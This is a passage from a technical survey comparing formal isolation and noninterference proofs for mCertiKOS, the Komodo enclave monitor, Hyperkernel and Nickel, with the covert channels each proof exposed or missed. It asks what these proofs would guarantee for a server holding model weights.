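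The boards are also very different from a GPU server. The AArch64 entries in the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* are mostly small embedded boards, such as the Raspberry Pi 4B and NVIDIA's Jetson TX2. This is despite rapid growth in verification: the Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* records Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft reporting that the share of Arm platforms with a verified seL4 had risen from 13% to 90% within a year. Even starting seL4 on an Arm server is not straightforward. Daniel Schwyn, of the cloud company Neutrality, points out in the 2026 summit abstracts that seL4 on Arm takes its memory layout from a description that developers supply at compile time, while Arm servers provide theirs only when they start. An x86 server could run a verified seL4 today, but only with hypervisor mode off, and the proof would cover functional correctness, not confidentiality.

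## What was proved about the CertiKOS kernel?

mCertiKOS is a small kernel for x86 processors from a group at Yale University. It has about 3,000 lines of C and 354 lines of assembly. In 2016, Costanzo and colleagues proved in Coq that a version of it keeps each process from learning the data of the others. This kernel does less than seL4, and its policy is simpler, because processes have no way to communicate at all. But the proof covers the kernel's assembly code, which the seL4 proofs assume to be correct, and it uses a more general way to describe what an observer may see.

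### What an observer may see

In the seL4 proof, a partition's view consists of everything in its extent. Costanzo and colleagues instead use an *observation function*, which takes a system state and a *principal* (a party whose knowledge the policy limits) and returns what that principal can see. The result can be part of the state or any value computed from it.

Suppose a program stores two salaries, x and y, and the company wants to publish only their average. If obs(p, s) stands for what principal p observes in state s, the policy for an outsider named Alice is

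obs(Alice, s) = (x + y) / 2

A state with salaries of 40 and 60 looks the same to Alice as one with 50 and 50. The program is secure for a principal p if every step satisfies this unwinding condition:

if obs(p, s) = obs(p, t), then obs(p, s′) = obs(p, t′)

where s and t are any states that satisfy the system's invariants, and s′ and t′ are any states one step after them. A step that raises both salaries by 10 passes, because the two averages stay equal. A step that copies x into y fails. The averages become 40 and 50, so Alice could now read off x. The condition permits the release of the average, but it forbids the program to rearrange the secrets so that the average reveals more.

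In Sabelfeld and Sands's terms, this is a policy about *what* the program releases. If Alice already knows one salary, she can work out the other from the average, and the policy allows that. Another example in the paper is a shared calendar that shows when a colleague is busy but not the details of the appointment.

The owner of a weight server could in principle define the client's observation as the model's answers, but Costanzo and colleagues did not try to prove anything about such a program. They used the observation function to describe full isolation for mCertiKOS. They also warn that the consequences of a complex observation function can be hard to understand, and they leave it to whoever writes one to keep it clear.

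### Secrets that appear for one step

The unwinding condition compares states after every step, so its result depends on what counts as a step. Costanzo and colleagues give the example of a function that stores x + y in a variable a. Alice may see a, x and y, but not b. The specification does the addition in one step. The code first copies b into a unnecessarily, then overwrites a with x + y. If b is 5 in one starting state and 9 in the other, what Alice sees differs between the two after the first line and matches again after the second. The code therefore fails the condition, which the specification passes, even though a no longer holds the secret when the function returns.

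The same thing happens in mCertiKOS. When a process uses an address that has no physical memory assigned to it, the kernel's page-fault handler allocates a page. All processes share one pool of pages, and the kernel always takes the first free page, so the page's physical address depends on how much memory the other processes have used. The handler needs this address to update the process's page table, so for a short time a register that counts as visible to the process contains information about the other processes.

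Costanzo and colleagues therefore define security differently for the code. Each process has an *output buffer*, which represents a connection to the outside, such as a monitor or a network channel. At the code level, a process's observation is just this buffer, and the definition compares whole runs. If two runs start from states that look the same to the process, they must write the same data to its buffer, whether or not they end. A secret can pass through a register as long as it doesn't affect the output.

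Every step of the code must also either leave the buffer unchanged or append to it. Otherwise a program could print a secret and then erase it from the buffer, although output already shown on a monitor can't be taken back. The specification has no such rule because its observation function covers everything that could influence later output, including memory, which changes constantly.

Ignoring the intermediate states of a system call is safe here because mCertiKOS runs on one processor and never switches processes in the middle of a call. This reasoning fails on several processors. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a kernel that counts attempts to send messages. The kernel raises the counter, finds that the policy forbids the message, and lowers the counter again. The counter is back at its original value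 when the call ends, but a thread on another processor can read the raised value before then. Sun and colleagues class the CertiKOS method with the refinement methods for sequential systems, which hide these intermediate states and so miss the leak.

### From the system calls to the assembly code

The proof of the unwinding condition concerns only the specifications of the system calls. A *simulation*, a step-by-step correspondence between two descriptions of a system, then extends the result to the code. Costanzo and colleagues require three things of it:

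- Whenever the specification takes a step, the code can take zero or more steps that lead to a corresponding state.
- When the specification has finished, so has the code.
- If two states of the specification look the same to a principal, the corresponding states of the code also look the same to that principal.

The third requirement is the one added to preserve security. It rules out cases like the swap in the first section, where the code left a secret in a public variable.

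The first requirement shows that the code can do what the specification describes, but does not rule out other behavior. The theorem therefore also requires the lowest-level machine to be deterministic, so that the only possible run from a given state is the one that matches the specification. The seL4 refinement works in the other direction and shows directly that the specification allows everything the code can do.

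In mCertiKOS the correspondence passes through 32 layers, from the system calls at the top to a model of the x86 hardware at the bottom. Each layer implements its operations with those of the layer below, and the proof takes the behaviour of the hardware model as given. Some operations are written in C and others in assembly. C doesn't represent processor registers, so a proof about C code can't show that a register leaks nothing. The Yale group solved this with CompCertX, an extension of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. CompCertX translates the C code to assembly and supplies a simulation between the two, so every layer ends up in the same language. A later proof for the Linux hypervisor KVM (abstract archived by CPS-VO) also establishes noninterference at the top layer and extends it to the implementation.

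Most of this structure already existed, because the group had earlier proved mCertiKOS functionally correct. The security proof added 6,285 lines of Coq. Nelson (2019), in a paper on the Serval verification framework, puts the specifications and proofs of CertiKOS as a whole at roughly 200,000 lines. Checking them takes a few hours, according to the CertiKOS project's instructions.

### The view of one process

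Each process is a principal of its own. A process can observe:

- the value at each of its virtual addresses, but not the physical address where the value is stored
- its saved registers, and the processor's registers while it is running
- its output buffer
- its remaining memory quota and its number of children
- whether it exists yet, and whether it is running now.

The unwinding condition does not hold for this view as it stands. While another process runs, the observer can't see the registers, including the one that points to the next instruction. Two states that look the same to the observer may therefore be about to execute different instructions. If one instruction switches back to the observer and the other doesn't, the resulting states look different to the observer.

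Costanzo and colleagues deal with this by adding one more description above the top layer, in which the observer is always running. A process gives up the processor with a call named *yield*. In the new description, the observer's yield, everything the other processes do, and the switch back to the observer are a single step. The proof that this big step is secure has three parts:

- *Confidentiality*: if the observer yields in two states that look the same to it, the resulting states also look the same to it.
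- *Integrity*: whatever another process does while the observer is waiting, the observer's view stays the same.
- *Confidentiality restore*: if the kernel switches back to the observer in two states that look the same to it, the resulting states look the same too.

The other processes may take ten steps in one run and a million in the second, because the integrity part of the proof applies to each step separately. Of the 1,621 lines of proof about individual operations, 960 are about yield.

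In this model, a process can't detect how long it was paused or whether any other process ran meanwhile. A partition on seL4 always has access to the number of timer ticks that have passed. mCertiKOS's isolation looks stronger here only because its model has no clock.

### Leaks that the proof brought to light

mCertiKOS really had the flaw that the thread identifiers illustrated in the first section, because it gave each new process the lowest free ID. In the secure version, process i with c existing children gives its next child the ID

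i × m + c + 1

where m is the maximum number of children that any process may have. With m = 3, the children of process 1 get the IDs 4, 5 and 6, and those of process 2 get 7, 8 and 9. Two processes never draw on the same range, so neither can influence the IDs that the other receives. Costanzo and colleagues report that process creation was the only operation that needed a major change.

A second leak involved CR2, the register where an x86 processor records the address that caused a page fault. The kernel did not save or clear CR2 when it switched processes. The next process could call the page-fault handler without having caused a fault, and the handler would then use an address from the previous process. One extra line of assembly now clears the register. The PAR_EL1 fault in seL4 was similar, but it was in code that the seL4 proofs assume to be correct. The mCertiKOS proof exposed the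 CR2 leak because its machine model includes that register and its theorem covers the process-switching code.

Two other problems required new invariants. The first concerned two virtual addresses of one process that refer to the same physical page. To the process, this state looks the same as one in which the addresses refer to different pages with identical contents. But if the process writes to one address, the value at the other changes only if the page is shared, so the process can now tell the states apart. The proof rules this out with the invariant that no page appears more than once in mCertiKOS's page tables.

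The other problem was running out of memory. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues describe how one program can send another a bit by taking or leaving the last free page, which the second program detects by trying to allocate a page. In mCertiKOS each process has a quota, and the total unused quota never exceeds the number of free pages. If no page is free, every process must have used up its quota. The kernel therefore refuses a request only when the process has used up its own quota. The process can already see that quota, so it learns nothing about other processes from the refusal.

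### What the theorem leaves out

Costanzo and colleagues acknowledge that their machine model is simpler than a real processor. They extended CompCert's x86 model with features the kernel needs, such as separate kernel and user modes, but the model still lacks many instructions that an ordinary program could use. One is RDTSC, which reads a counter that goes up with every clock cycle. A process could use it to measure how long others had been running. They suggest setting a processor flag that makes RDTSC trap into the kernel, which could then end the process or return a time that reflects only that process's own activity.

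Like any proof of this kind, this one assumes that the instructions included in the model behave as it describes. The assumption about user programs is more worrying, because the theorem stops applying once a program does something for which the model defines no result, and an attacker can write such a program deliberately. Costanzo and colleagues call this "quite a heavyweight assumption". They planned to replace the model of user programs with a simpler one, in which an instruction may trap into the kernel, access memory through the kernel's page tables, or read and write registers. An evaluator would then only have to check that the remaining instructions access only the modelled registers.

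The theorem also starts from a system that is already set up, and it assumes that the boot loader calls the initialisation routine correctly. The proof doesn't cover the last steps of compilation. Nelson's list of trusted components includes the assembler, the linker and the program that prints the assembly code as text. The developers did delete the original C code and keep only its representation in Coq, so no second copy can diverge from the verified one.

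When other researchers rebuilt the kernel to verify it with automatic solvers, they found a gap that the paper does not mention. The kernel loads a program file when it creates a process. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues report that the specification treats this loading as having no effect, but the code allocates pages and uses up memory quota. A process can read its quota, so the specification is wrong about something that processes can see. The functional correctness proof missed the error because, as Nelson explains, it assumes that the loading code is correct. This qualifies the paper's claim that its authors verified all of the kernel's code.

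The isolation also has an exception, which Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues point out in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*. The theorem covers processes that already exist, but not what a parent passes to a child when creating it. With the formula above and m = 3, a process with ID 8 must be the second child of process 2, so its ID reveals that its parent already had a child. A parent also chooses the child's quota, which the child can read. A process that held weights could therefore pass small pieces of them to its children as quotas without violating the theorem.

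Later work removed some of these limits. In the 2016 version, a program that never yields keeps the processor to itself. Liu and others at Yale added a verified timer interrupt handler and a real-time scheduler, so that the kernel can interrupt user programs. They proved isolation in time as well as in memory, provided that the processor's internal hardware creates no timing channels. A 2019 abstract from the PLDI conference describes the security part as an extension of the existing noninterference proof. Liu, Shao and colleagues then verified a kernel that sets the priorities of its partitions while it runs, and proved that it also isolates them (*Compositional Virtual Timelines*, 2022).

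### A server without messages

Costanzo and colleagues concede that the property they proved for mCertiKOS does not improve on the one proved for seL4. They see their method as the contribution, because it handles assembly code and a wide range of policies. The mCertiKOS and seL4 theorems differ in several ways that matter for a server holding model weights.

| | seL4 | mCertiKOS (2016) |
|---|---|---|
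| Flows between programs | whatever the configuration permits | none between existing processes |
| Switches between programs | fixed time slices | when a process yields |
| Kernel's assembly code | assumed correct | verified |
| From C to machine code | automatic check of the binary on some processors | verified compiler, trusted assembler and linker |
| User programs | arbitrary, but limited to registers and permitted memory | only those whose behaviour the x86 model defines |

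seL4's capabilities can accommodate the small server with the weights in W, the inference program in I and the client in C. That server would not work as three processes on mCertiKOS, because W can't send the weights to process I or share a page with it, and process I can't pass an answer to C.

The designer would have to put all three into one process. The other processes on the machine could then learn nothing about the weights, which would be useful if the server also ran monitoring tools or another customer's programs. But the server couldn't receive prompts, because the top layer has an operation for output and none for input. The theorem also doesn't restrict what a process writes to its own output buffer. A bug in the code that formats answers could send out the weight file, and no boundary inside the process would stop it.

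Nelson and colleagues describe a common way to handle systems that must release some information. The developers prove noninterference only for the part that releases nothing, and separately prove that the rest meets its specification. This keeps the noninterference theorem simple but limits what it covers. In a weight server that consists of a single process, the theorem would not cover anything that handles the weights.

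When they published, Costanzo and colleagues had started to add communication between processes. In their latest version, all processes with IDs up to a chosen number k could exchange messages, and the theorem held for observers with higher IDs. W, I and C could then be separate processes within this group, and no information would flow from the group to unrelated programs outside it. But the theorem would not restrict messages inside the group, so W could send the weights directly to C.

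## What was proved about the Komodo enclave monitor?

seL4 and mCertiKOS take the place of the usual operating system. Komodo, a research project at Microsoft, leaves the usual operating system running and assumes that an attacker controls it. Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017), in *Komodo*, describe a *monitor*, a small program with more privileges than the operating system, which creates and runs enclaves. They proved that the monitor's assembly code meets its specification, and that the specification protects the contents of an enclave from the operating system and from other enclaves. To their knowledge, no other enclave implementation had such a proof. The approach is attractive for a weight server, which could go on using Linux for its network and storage. A break-in to Linux would not by itself expose what the enclave holds.

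### Enclaves without special instructions

Komodo was modelled on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a set of instructions in Intel processors. SGX reserves a region of memory, which the memory controller encrypts. The operating system decides which enclave gets which page of this region but can't read the pages. The processor records each page's owner, type, address and permissions in a table that no software can access directly. SGX instructions check and update this table. The instruction that adds a page to an enclave has to check that the page is free and the enclave is in the right state, and guard against another processor core claiming the page at the same moment. Ferraiuolo and colleagues consider the mechanism nearly as complex as a microkernel, built from "an inscrutable mix of silicon and microcode". Microcode is the set of small programs inside a processor that carry out its complicated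 instructions.

The Komodo paper's main observation is that software can keep the table instead of the hardware. Komodo needs only four things from the hardware and does the rest in software. The hardware must provide isolated memory, protected modes in which the monitor and the enclaves can run, a way to prove which monitor is running, and a source of random numbers.

The prototype gets its protected modes from TrustZone, a feature of many ARM processors that divides execution into a *normal world* and a *secure world*. Linux and its applications run in the normal world. In the secure world, the monitor runs in the privileged modes and the enclaves run in user mode. The operating system calls the monitor with a special instruction.

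### The life of an enclave

Suppose the owner of a small model wants to run the inference program in a Komodo enclave on somebody else's machine. The operating system first picks two free pages of secure memory and calls the monitor to turn them into a new, empty enclave. The monitor records the owner and type of every secure page in a table called the PageDB, and the call fails if either page is already in use. Because the untrusted operating system always chooses the pages, Komodo has no shared pool of pages like the one in mCertiKOS, which could leak information without quotas.

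The operating system then adds page tables, threads and data pages. To fill a data page, it specifies an ordinary page, and the monitor copies the contents. The enclave's initial data therefore comes from memory the operating system can read, so it can't include the weights unless they are encrypted. The operating system can also give the enclave *insecure pages*, ordinary memory that both sides can use to communicate.

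During construction, the monitor computes a hash over the address, permissions and initial contents of each secure data page and the entry point of each thread. The Finalise call makes this hash the enclave's permanent *measurement* and allows the enclave to run. If the operating system has tampered with the inference program, the measurement will be different.

To start a thread, the operating system calls Enter and passes up to three numbers. The enclave runs until it calls Exit with a return value, causes a fault, or is interrupted. After an interrupt, the monitor saves the registers in the thread's own page, and the operating system can call Resume later. After a fault, the operating system receives only an error code.

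The owner still needs *attestation*, evidence of which software is running, before entrusting the enclave with a key to the weights. An enclave can call Attest with 32 bytes of its own data, which can tie a public key to the enclave. The monitor uses a secret key generated at boot to compute a tag from this data and the enclave's measurement, and returns the tag. Other enclaves on the same machine can have the monitor check the tag, but a remote owner can't. Ferraiuolo and colleagues left remote attestation to a trusted enclave that they had not yet built.

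If the enclave needs more room for the decrypted weights, the operating system can give it *spare pages*, which the enclave itself turns into data pages or page tables. To shut the enclave down, the operating system calls Stop, which prevents the enclave from running again, and then calls Remove on each page. A removed page may have held plaintext weights, but it stays in secure memory. When it next serves as a data page, the monitor fills it with zeros or with contents supplied by the operating system.

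### How the proof treats code that nobody has seen

The specification is written in Dafny, a language whose checker turns claims about programs into formulas for Z3. Part of it models the processor with only 25 instructions, which are enough for the monitor, and the checker rejects monitor code that uses any others. Enclaves may run any user-mode instruction. Instead of modelling all of these, Ferraiuolo and colleagues assume that a running enclave may put any values into the user registers and into every page it can write to. The model finds those pages by following the page tables, so a monitor that accidentally gave one enclave write access to another's page would fail the proof.

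The other main part of the specification defines the monitor calls. For most of them, a function computes the new PageDB and the result code from the old PageDB and the arguments. Before a call returns, the monitor must also restore certain registers and zero all others except those that carry results, so that no secrets are left behind.

The developers wrote the monitor in Vale, a language for assembly code annotated with what each piece requires and guarantees. The Vale tool produces a representation of the instructions and a proposed proof, and the Dafny verifier checks both. A bug in Vale can make this check fail but can't make it accept faulty code. A small trusted printer then writes the instructions as assembly text. The verified code doesn't pass through a compiler, and the proof covers the code that switches between the operating system and enclaves.

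Some of the code looks strange as a result. The monitor returns to an enclave from a loop, which needs a flag to signal when to stop. At that point every register the enclave can see already holds the enclave's values, so the developers put the flag in the lowest bit of the monitor's stack pointer. They preferred ugly verified code to a more complicated model that everybody would have to trust.

### What the attacker controls and sees

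The attacker controls the operating system and any hypervisor, and has an enclave that cooperates with it. It can make any monitor calls in any order, trigger interrupts, and decide when the other enclaves run. While the monitor runs on one processor core, the operating system may be reading or changing insecure memory from another.

The proof describes the attacker's view by defining when two states look the same to it. In the notation of the earlier sections, alike(adv, s, t) holds if s and t agree on all of these:

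- the general-purpose registers, and the separate copies of registers that the processor keeps for its various modes, except those for monitor mode
- all insecure memory
- everything in the pages of the cooperating enclave
- which secure pages are free, and the type of every other secure page
- the full contents of all page tables and of the pages that describe each enclave
- whether each thread is suspended.

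The attacker doesn't see the data pages of other enclaves or the registers saved for their threads. Komodo thus protects the contents of an enclave's memory and treats its layout as public. Ferraiuolo and colleagues write that the operating system can't tell whether an enclave has used a spare page for data or for a page table. The confidentiality theorem doesn't establish this, because the attacker's view includes page types.

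### One statement, two observers

Confidentiality and integrity have the same form in Komodo. Before any exceptions, the statement is

if alike(L, s, t), and one call to the monitor leads from s to s′ and from t to t′, then alike(L, s′, t′)

For confidentiality, the observer L is the attacker. Suppose states s and t differ only in the weights that an enclave holds, and the operating system calls Enter in each. When control returns to the operating system, its registers and all insecure memory must be the same in both cases.

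For integrity, L is a trusted enclave. What this enclave holds after a call may depend only on what was already visible to it, so no other software can put its own data into the enclave's memory. *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2019) points out that the theorem would still allow a monitor call that overwrote the enclave's memory with zeros, because the memory would be equal in both runs. According to the paper, the functional specification rules out such a call. Nelson and colleagues also ported Komodo to RISC-V and verified it with a solver.

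One call to Enter can run the enclave for a long time, and the enclave can make any number of requests to the monitor before the call ends. The proof can skip the intermediate states because no hostile code runs on that core during the call. Hostile code on other cores can read only insecure memory, which the monitor never writes to.

The observer's own enclave runs unknown code, so nothing guarantees that it does the same thing in both runs. The proof treats the enclave's results as an unknown function of everything the enclave can see and a random seed, and assumes that the seed is the same in both runs. The proof must then show that the monitor gives the enclave the same registers and memory in both runs.

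### The permitted releases

The confidentiality theorem makes exceptions for declassification. Most of them are *axioms*, statements that the proof assumes without proving. Each of the four axioms has conditions that limit where the proof may use it.

| What the operating system may learn | How the proof handles it |
|---|---|
| The type of exception or interrupt that ended the run | an axiom for the state right after enclave code has run |
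| Which request the enclave made, including a call to Exit | an axiom for the state right after such a request |
| The value passed to Exit | an axiom that requires a call to Exit |
| Which pages the enclave allocated or freed | an axiom that requires a memory-management request |
| What the enclave writes to insecure pages, and where | no axiom; the model treats the writes as unpredictable but unrelated to the enclave's state |

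The conditions matter because the contents of register R0 vary. When an enclave makes a request, R0 contains the request's number, which the operating system is allowed to learn. When an interrupt arrives, R0 may contain part of the weights. If an axiom released R0 in both cases, a monitor that leaked weights could still be proved secure.

The last row is the largest exception. A real enclave's writes depend on its state, and a careless program could copy the weights into an insecure page. The model excludes this kind of leak, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Exit values can also leak a lot of data. Each one has 32 bits, and a round trip into an enclave and back takes 738 cycles on the prototype's 900 MHz processor, so a program that leaked one value per exit could send out a gigabyte in about three and a half minutes.

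The axioms also weaken what the theorem implies about long runs. Ferraiuolo and colleagues argue that their result extends to an endless sequence of calls, because everything it assumes at the start of a call also holds at the end. But if an enclave exits with different values in the two runs, the operating system's registers differ, and the theorem no longer applies to the next call. The theorem can still cover pairs of runs in which the enclave releases the same information. Nelson and colleagues conclude that someone has to audit the axioms and that the condition on single steps no longer implies a property of whole runs. They also consider Komodo's property closer to nonleakage than to the original noninterference.

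### What the enclave must do for itself

Ferraiuolo and colleagues did not try to prove that enclaves use Komodo correctly. The program inside an enclave must keep secrets out of its exit values and insecure pages, and avoid revealing them through the processor's caches. It must also check whatever it receives from the operating system, since a malformed prompt could otherwise take over the inference program. *Cerisier* (2026), which presents a logic for proofs about programs that rely on attestation, points out that Komodo and several other verified enclave systems lack proofs that enclaves use them correctly. Its proofs cover enclaves together with their clients, even when arbitrary hostile code is running, but on a different kind of machine.

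A weight server would also need a GPU. An enclave can address at most 1 GB of memory, too little for a large model, and no monitor call gives it access to a device. The only memory an enclave could share with a GPU is insecure memory, which the operating system can read. The weights would have to pass through that memory encrypted, and the GPU would have to decrypt them.

### Size, effort and speed

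Komodo consists of 2,710 lines of Vale code, with 18,655 lines of proof. The trusted specification is longer than the code, at 4,446 lines. About a quarter of it is the processor model, and only 175 lines state the noninterference properties. A complete check takes four hours on one core and less on several.

The project took about two person-years, not counting hashing code from earlier work. The developers began with a C version that had only about 950 lines, including assembly, and no attestation, but it still contained critical bugs. The call that creates an enclave takes two free pages, and nobody had considered that the operating system might name the same page twice. In another case, the monitor checked that a supposedly insecure page did not belong to an enclave, but did not check whether it belonged to the monitor itself.

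Verification did not make Komodo slow. Entering and leaving an enclave took 738 cycles, compared with about 7,100 for SGX, as measured by another group. The SGX processor ran at 2 GHz, so it is fairer to compare times, which were roughly 0.8 microseconds for Komodo and 3.6 for SGX. The SGX processor also encrypted its memory, so the comparison is still inexact. Producing an attestation took Komodo 12,411 cycles. The developers also ported a notary program, which numbers and signs documents, and it ran as fast in an enclave as in an ordinary Linux process. The program needed only 145 kB of memory, so the test shows little about programs that move a lot of data.

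### What the proof assumes

- *Processor model.* Ferraiuolo and colleagues wrote the model by hand and did not prove that it agrees with any other formal description of ARM. It leaves out caches, devices, most control registers and floating-point registers. If an enclave may use floating point, as an inference program probably would, the theorem doesn't cover the values it leaves in those registers.
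- *One core.* The monitor and all enclaves share a single core, although the operating system may use several. The developers suggest putting one lock around the whole monitor, which would preserve the style of reasoning in the current proofs. Lebedev, Hogan and colleagues (2018), in *Sanctorum*, describe a similar monitor for RISC-V machines with several processors, but they claim a verified specification and not, as for Komodo, verified code.
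- *Bootloader.* Unverified C and assembly code sets up the monitor's memory and exception handlers before Linux starts.
- *Randomness.* The hardware must supply random numbers that an attacker can't predict, since the attestation key depends on them.
- *Memory protection.* The hardware must keep the operating system and all devices out of secure memory. If the attacker may also tamper with the memory chips, it must encrypt this memory or keep it on the processor chip.
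- *Timing and caches.* The theorem covers neither. It does rule out one attack known from SGX, in which the operating system provokes page faults to find out which pages an enclave uses.
- *Tools.* Dafny, Z3, the assembly printer, the assembler and the linker must work correctly.

The prototype does not meet the assumption about memory. It runs on a Raspberry Pi 2, which can't isolate secure memory or provide hardware-backed attestation, and Ferraiuolo and colleagues say it "offers no practical security". They expect that porting it to a suitable ARM board would change only the boot configuration, not the proof or the speed.

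The other assumptions also matter in practice. When the developers first ran the verified monitor, they found several bugs, all in trusted or incompletely specified parts. For example, the printer had mixed up two sets of registers, and the bootloader, monitor and Linux driver had configured the caches inconsistently.

### Can software be repaired faster than hardware?

Ferraiuolo and colleagues present Komodo mainly as an argument about how to build enclaves. *Hardware is the new software* (Baumann, 2017) argues more generally that Intel's extensions have become almost as complex as software but still reach users as slowly as new hardware. The Komodo paper's example is the second version of SGX, which lets a running enclave change its memory. Intel specified it in October 2014 but three years later had not announced a processor that supported it. The Komodo developers added a comparable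 feature in about six person-months, of which the noninterference proofs took three person-weeks. Many existing proofs needed little change because the solver could check them again.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to software. The six months went into changing a prototype that had no users, whereas Intel's three years include all the work of bringing a processor to market. SGX is also less rigid than it appears in this comparison. Its instructions apparently run in microcode, and Intel had already patched at least one vulnerability by 2017. Updating a monitor also cannot add missing memory encryption or fix a faulty processor.

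A monitor would help a great deal with flaws between these extremes. Some Intel processors could already divide their caches between programs, and doing this whenever an enclave starts would stop certain cache attacks, but SGX doesn't do it. A monitor on suitable hardware could be updated to do so. In Komodo's design, the hardware or an early bootloader also attests to the monitor's hash, so the owner of the weights could withhold the key from any machine that still runs the old version.

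A quick repair also requires the proof to pass again after the code changes. The developers' most frustrating problem was that small changes made the solver run out of time on proofs that seemed unrelated. *Mariposa* (2023), a study of six verification projects, found such instability in a non-trivial number of solver queries, and newer solver versions often made it worse. Komodo's repository includes its own copies of Dafny and Z3, but Microsoft's *Project Komodo* page describes the project as unmaintained, and the repository has been read-only since November 2023. The developers showed that a small team can extend a verified monitor within months, but nobody had to fix a flaw in Komodo while real users depended on it, so the project offers no direct evidence of how quickly an emergency repair could be made.

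## What can automated solvers prove about confidentiality?

Komodo's developers used Z3, but they wrote almost seven lines of proof for every line of code to guide it. *Push-button verification* is meant to avoid this work. Developers write a specification, a policy and a few auxiliary definitions, and the solver either proves that there are no violations or returns one as a counterexample. A group at the University of Washington developed the approach in three projects. Hyperkernel (2017) is a kernel with proofs of correctness and memory isolation, Nickel (2018) added noninterference, and Serval (2019) applied similar methods to new versions of CertiKOS and Komodo. The automation only works for kernels with certain designs, so much of the effort went into changing what the kernels do.

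### Why every operation needs a small bound

The verifier first has to turn code into a formula. It does this by *symbolic evaluation*, which means running the code on symbols instead of numbers. In their paper on Serval, Nelson and colleagues give the example of a six-instruction program that computes the sign of the number in a register. If the register starts as X, it ends as

−1 if X < 0, 1 if X > 0, and 0 otherwise

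This one expression covers every possible input. The verifier derives a second expression from the specification, and the solver searches for a value of X that makes the two differ.

A branch in the code adds a case to the expression. Loops are harder because the verifier has to unroll a loop into one copy of its body for each pass. If nothing limits the number of passes, the unrolling never ends. If the limit is the number of pages in memory, the unrolling ends, but the formula may be too large for the solver. *Hyperkernel* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, 2017) therefore requires a *finite interface*, in which every kernel operation must finish within a small number of steps that does not grow with the number of pages, files or processes.

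Ordinary Unix calls often break this rule. In standard Unix, for example, the call dup(oldfd) gives a program a second number for a file it already has open. The new number must be the lowest one not in use, so the kernel has to search a table to find it. Hyperkernel, which started from a small Unix-like teaching system called xv6, uses dup(oldfd, newfd) instead. The program picks the new number, and the kernel only checks that it is free.

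Memory works the same way. A program that wants a page specifies which one, and the kernel checks whether it is already in use. When a process ends, other programs return its pages one system call at a time, so the loop over those pages runs outside the kernel. Z3 checked all 50 system calls and other entry points in about 15 minutes. When Nelson and colleagues raised the maximum number of pages a hundredfold, the time did not noticeably increase.

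Hyperkernel simplifies the solver's task in two other ways. The kernel runs in its own address space, where each virtual address equals its physical address, so the proof does not have to model address translation for the kernel. The verifier works on LLVM's intermediate representation, a form between C and machine code whose semantics are simpler than C's.

### Isolated memory, open channels

The Hyperkernel project proved that its kernel's code refines a specification of each operation, and that this specification satisfies a list of general properties. One property is that if a process can write to a page, the page belongs to that process alone. A similar property covers reading.

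The second theorem caught errors that refinement could not. Hyperkernel lets programs manage the IOMMU's page tables, which determine what memory a device can reach. At first, the kernel could free the pages of such a table while a device was still using it. The specification had the same error as the code, so the two matched. The proof of the second theorem failed because its general properties forbid a device's page table from leading to a free page. On a weight server, an error like this could give a GPU access to memory that the kernel later assigns to somebody else.

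Memory isolation is still much weaker than noninterference. Hyperkernel lets every process read its list of free pages so that programs can choose one. A process that holds weights could take some pages and leave others, and another process could read the pattern from the list without either touching the other's memory. Letting programs choose pages made the kernel easier to verify, but it also let them learn more about each other. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues say they developed Nickel partly because of covert channels through Hyperkernel's system calls.

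### Nickel's seven conditions

Nickel uses unwinding conditions much like Rushby's, with one important change. As in the seL4 proof, the state determines who is acting, so dom(a, s), the domain of action a, depends on the state s. Let step(s, a) be the state after the action, output(s, a) its result, and alike(u, s, t) the relation under which domain u cannot tell s and t apart. The developers also supply an invariant. Z3 checks these conditions for all domains, actions and states that satisfy it:

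- The invariant holds at the start, and every action preserves it.
- For each u, alike is an equivalence relation.
- If alike(dom(a, s), s, t), then dom(a, s) = dom(a, t).
- If alike(u, s, t), then dom(a, s) may inform u exactly when dom(a, t) may.
- *Output consistency*: if alike(dom(a, s), s, t), then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
- *Local respect*: if dom(a, s) may not inform u, then alike(u, s, step(s, a)).
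- *Weak step consistency*: if alike(u, s, t) and alike(dom(a, s), s, t), then alike(u, step(s, a), step(t, a)).

To carry the result down to the code, Nickel requires the code and the specification to give the same output for every action.

### An error code that gives away a bit

One covert channel in the Nickel paper uses a call that reports a page's status. The call returns the error ENOENT if the page is free and EACCES if another thread is using it. Suppose the policy forbids information flow from thread T1 to thread T2 or the scheduler. T1 is running in state s, where page 7 is free. T1 allocates the page, which leads to state t.

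Local respect requires that s and t be alike to T2 and to the scheduler. When the scheduler switches to T2, s becomes s′ and t becomes t′, and weak step consistency requires that s′ and t′ be alike to T2. Output consistency then requires that T2 get the same answer in both states when it requests the status of page 7, but it gets ENOENT in s′ and EACCES in t′.

No definition of "alike" can fix this. If the developers decide that T2 can see which pages are free, T1's allocation violates local respect. If they decide that T2 can't, the status call violates output consistency. Either way, Z3 reports the failed condition, the operation and the states involved.

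The simplest fix is to return the same error in both cases, but that gives programmers less information when something goes wrong. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues recommend checking permissions first. In their kernel NiStar, pages belong to *containers*, which also hold the memory quotas. A redesigned status call could take a container and a page, and first check that the container exists and that the caller may read it. If either check fails, the call returns one fixed error. Otherwise it can return more specific errors.

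This closes the channel because NiStar's permissions let T1 write and T2 read the same object only if the policy allows T1 to inform T2. The policy here does not allow that, so T2 cannot read any container that T1 can change. T2 therefore gets the same answer whatever T1 allocates.

### Three applications of Nickel

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues applied Nickel to two kernels and to the communication rules of ARINC 653, an industrial standard for operating systems in aircraft.

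| | NiStar | NiKOS | ARINC 653 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 46 | 7 | 14 |
| Lines of policy | 26 | 14 | 33 |
| Lines of interface specification | 714 | 82 | 240 |
| Lines of invariants and relations | 716 | 156 | 146 |
| Lines of code behind the interface | 3,155 | 343 | none |
| Z3's time on four cores | 72 minutes | 7 seconds | 8 seconds |

NiStar is the most interesting of them for a weight server. It attaches three sets of tags to every object, for secrecy (S), integrity (I) and ownership (O). Information may flow from object 1 to object 2 if

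S₁ − O₁ ⊆ S₂ ∪ O₂ and I₂ − O₂ ⊆ I₁ ∪ O₁

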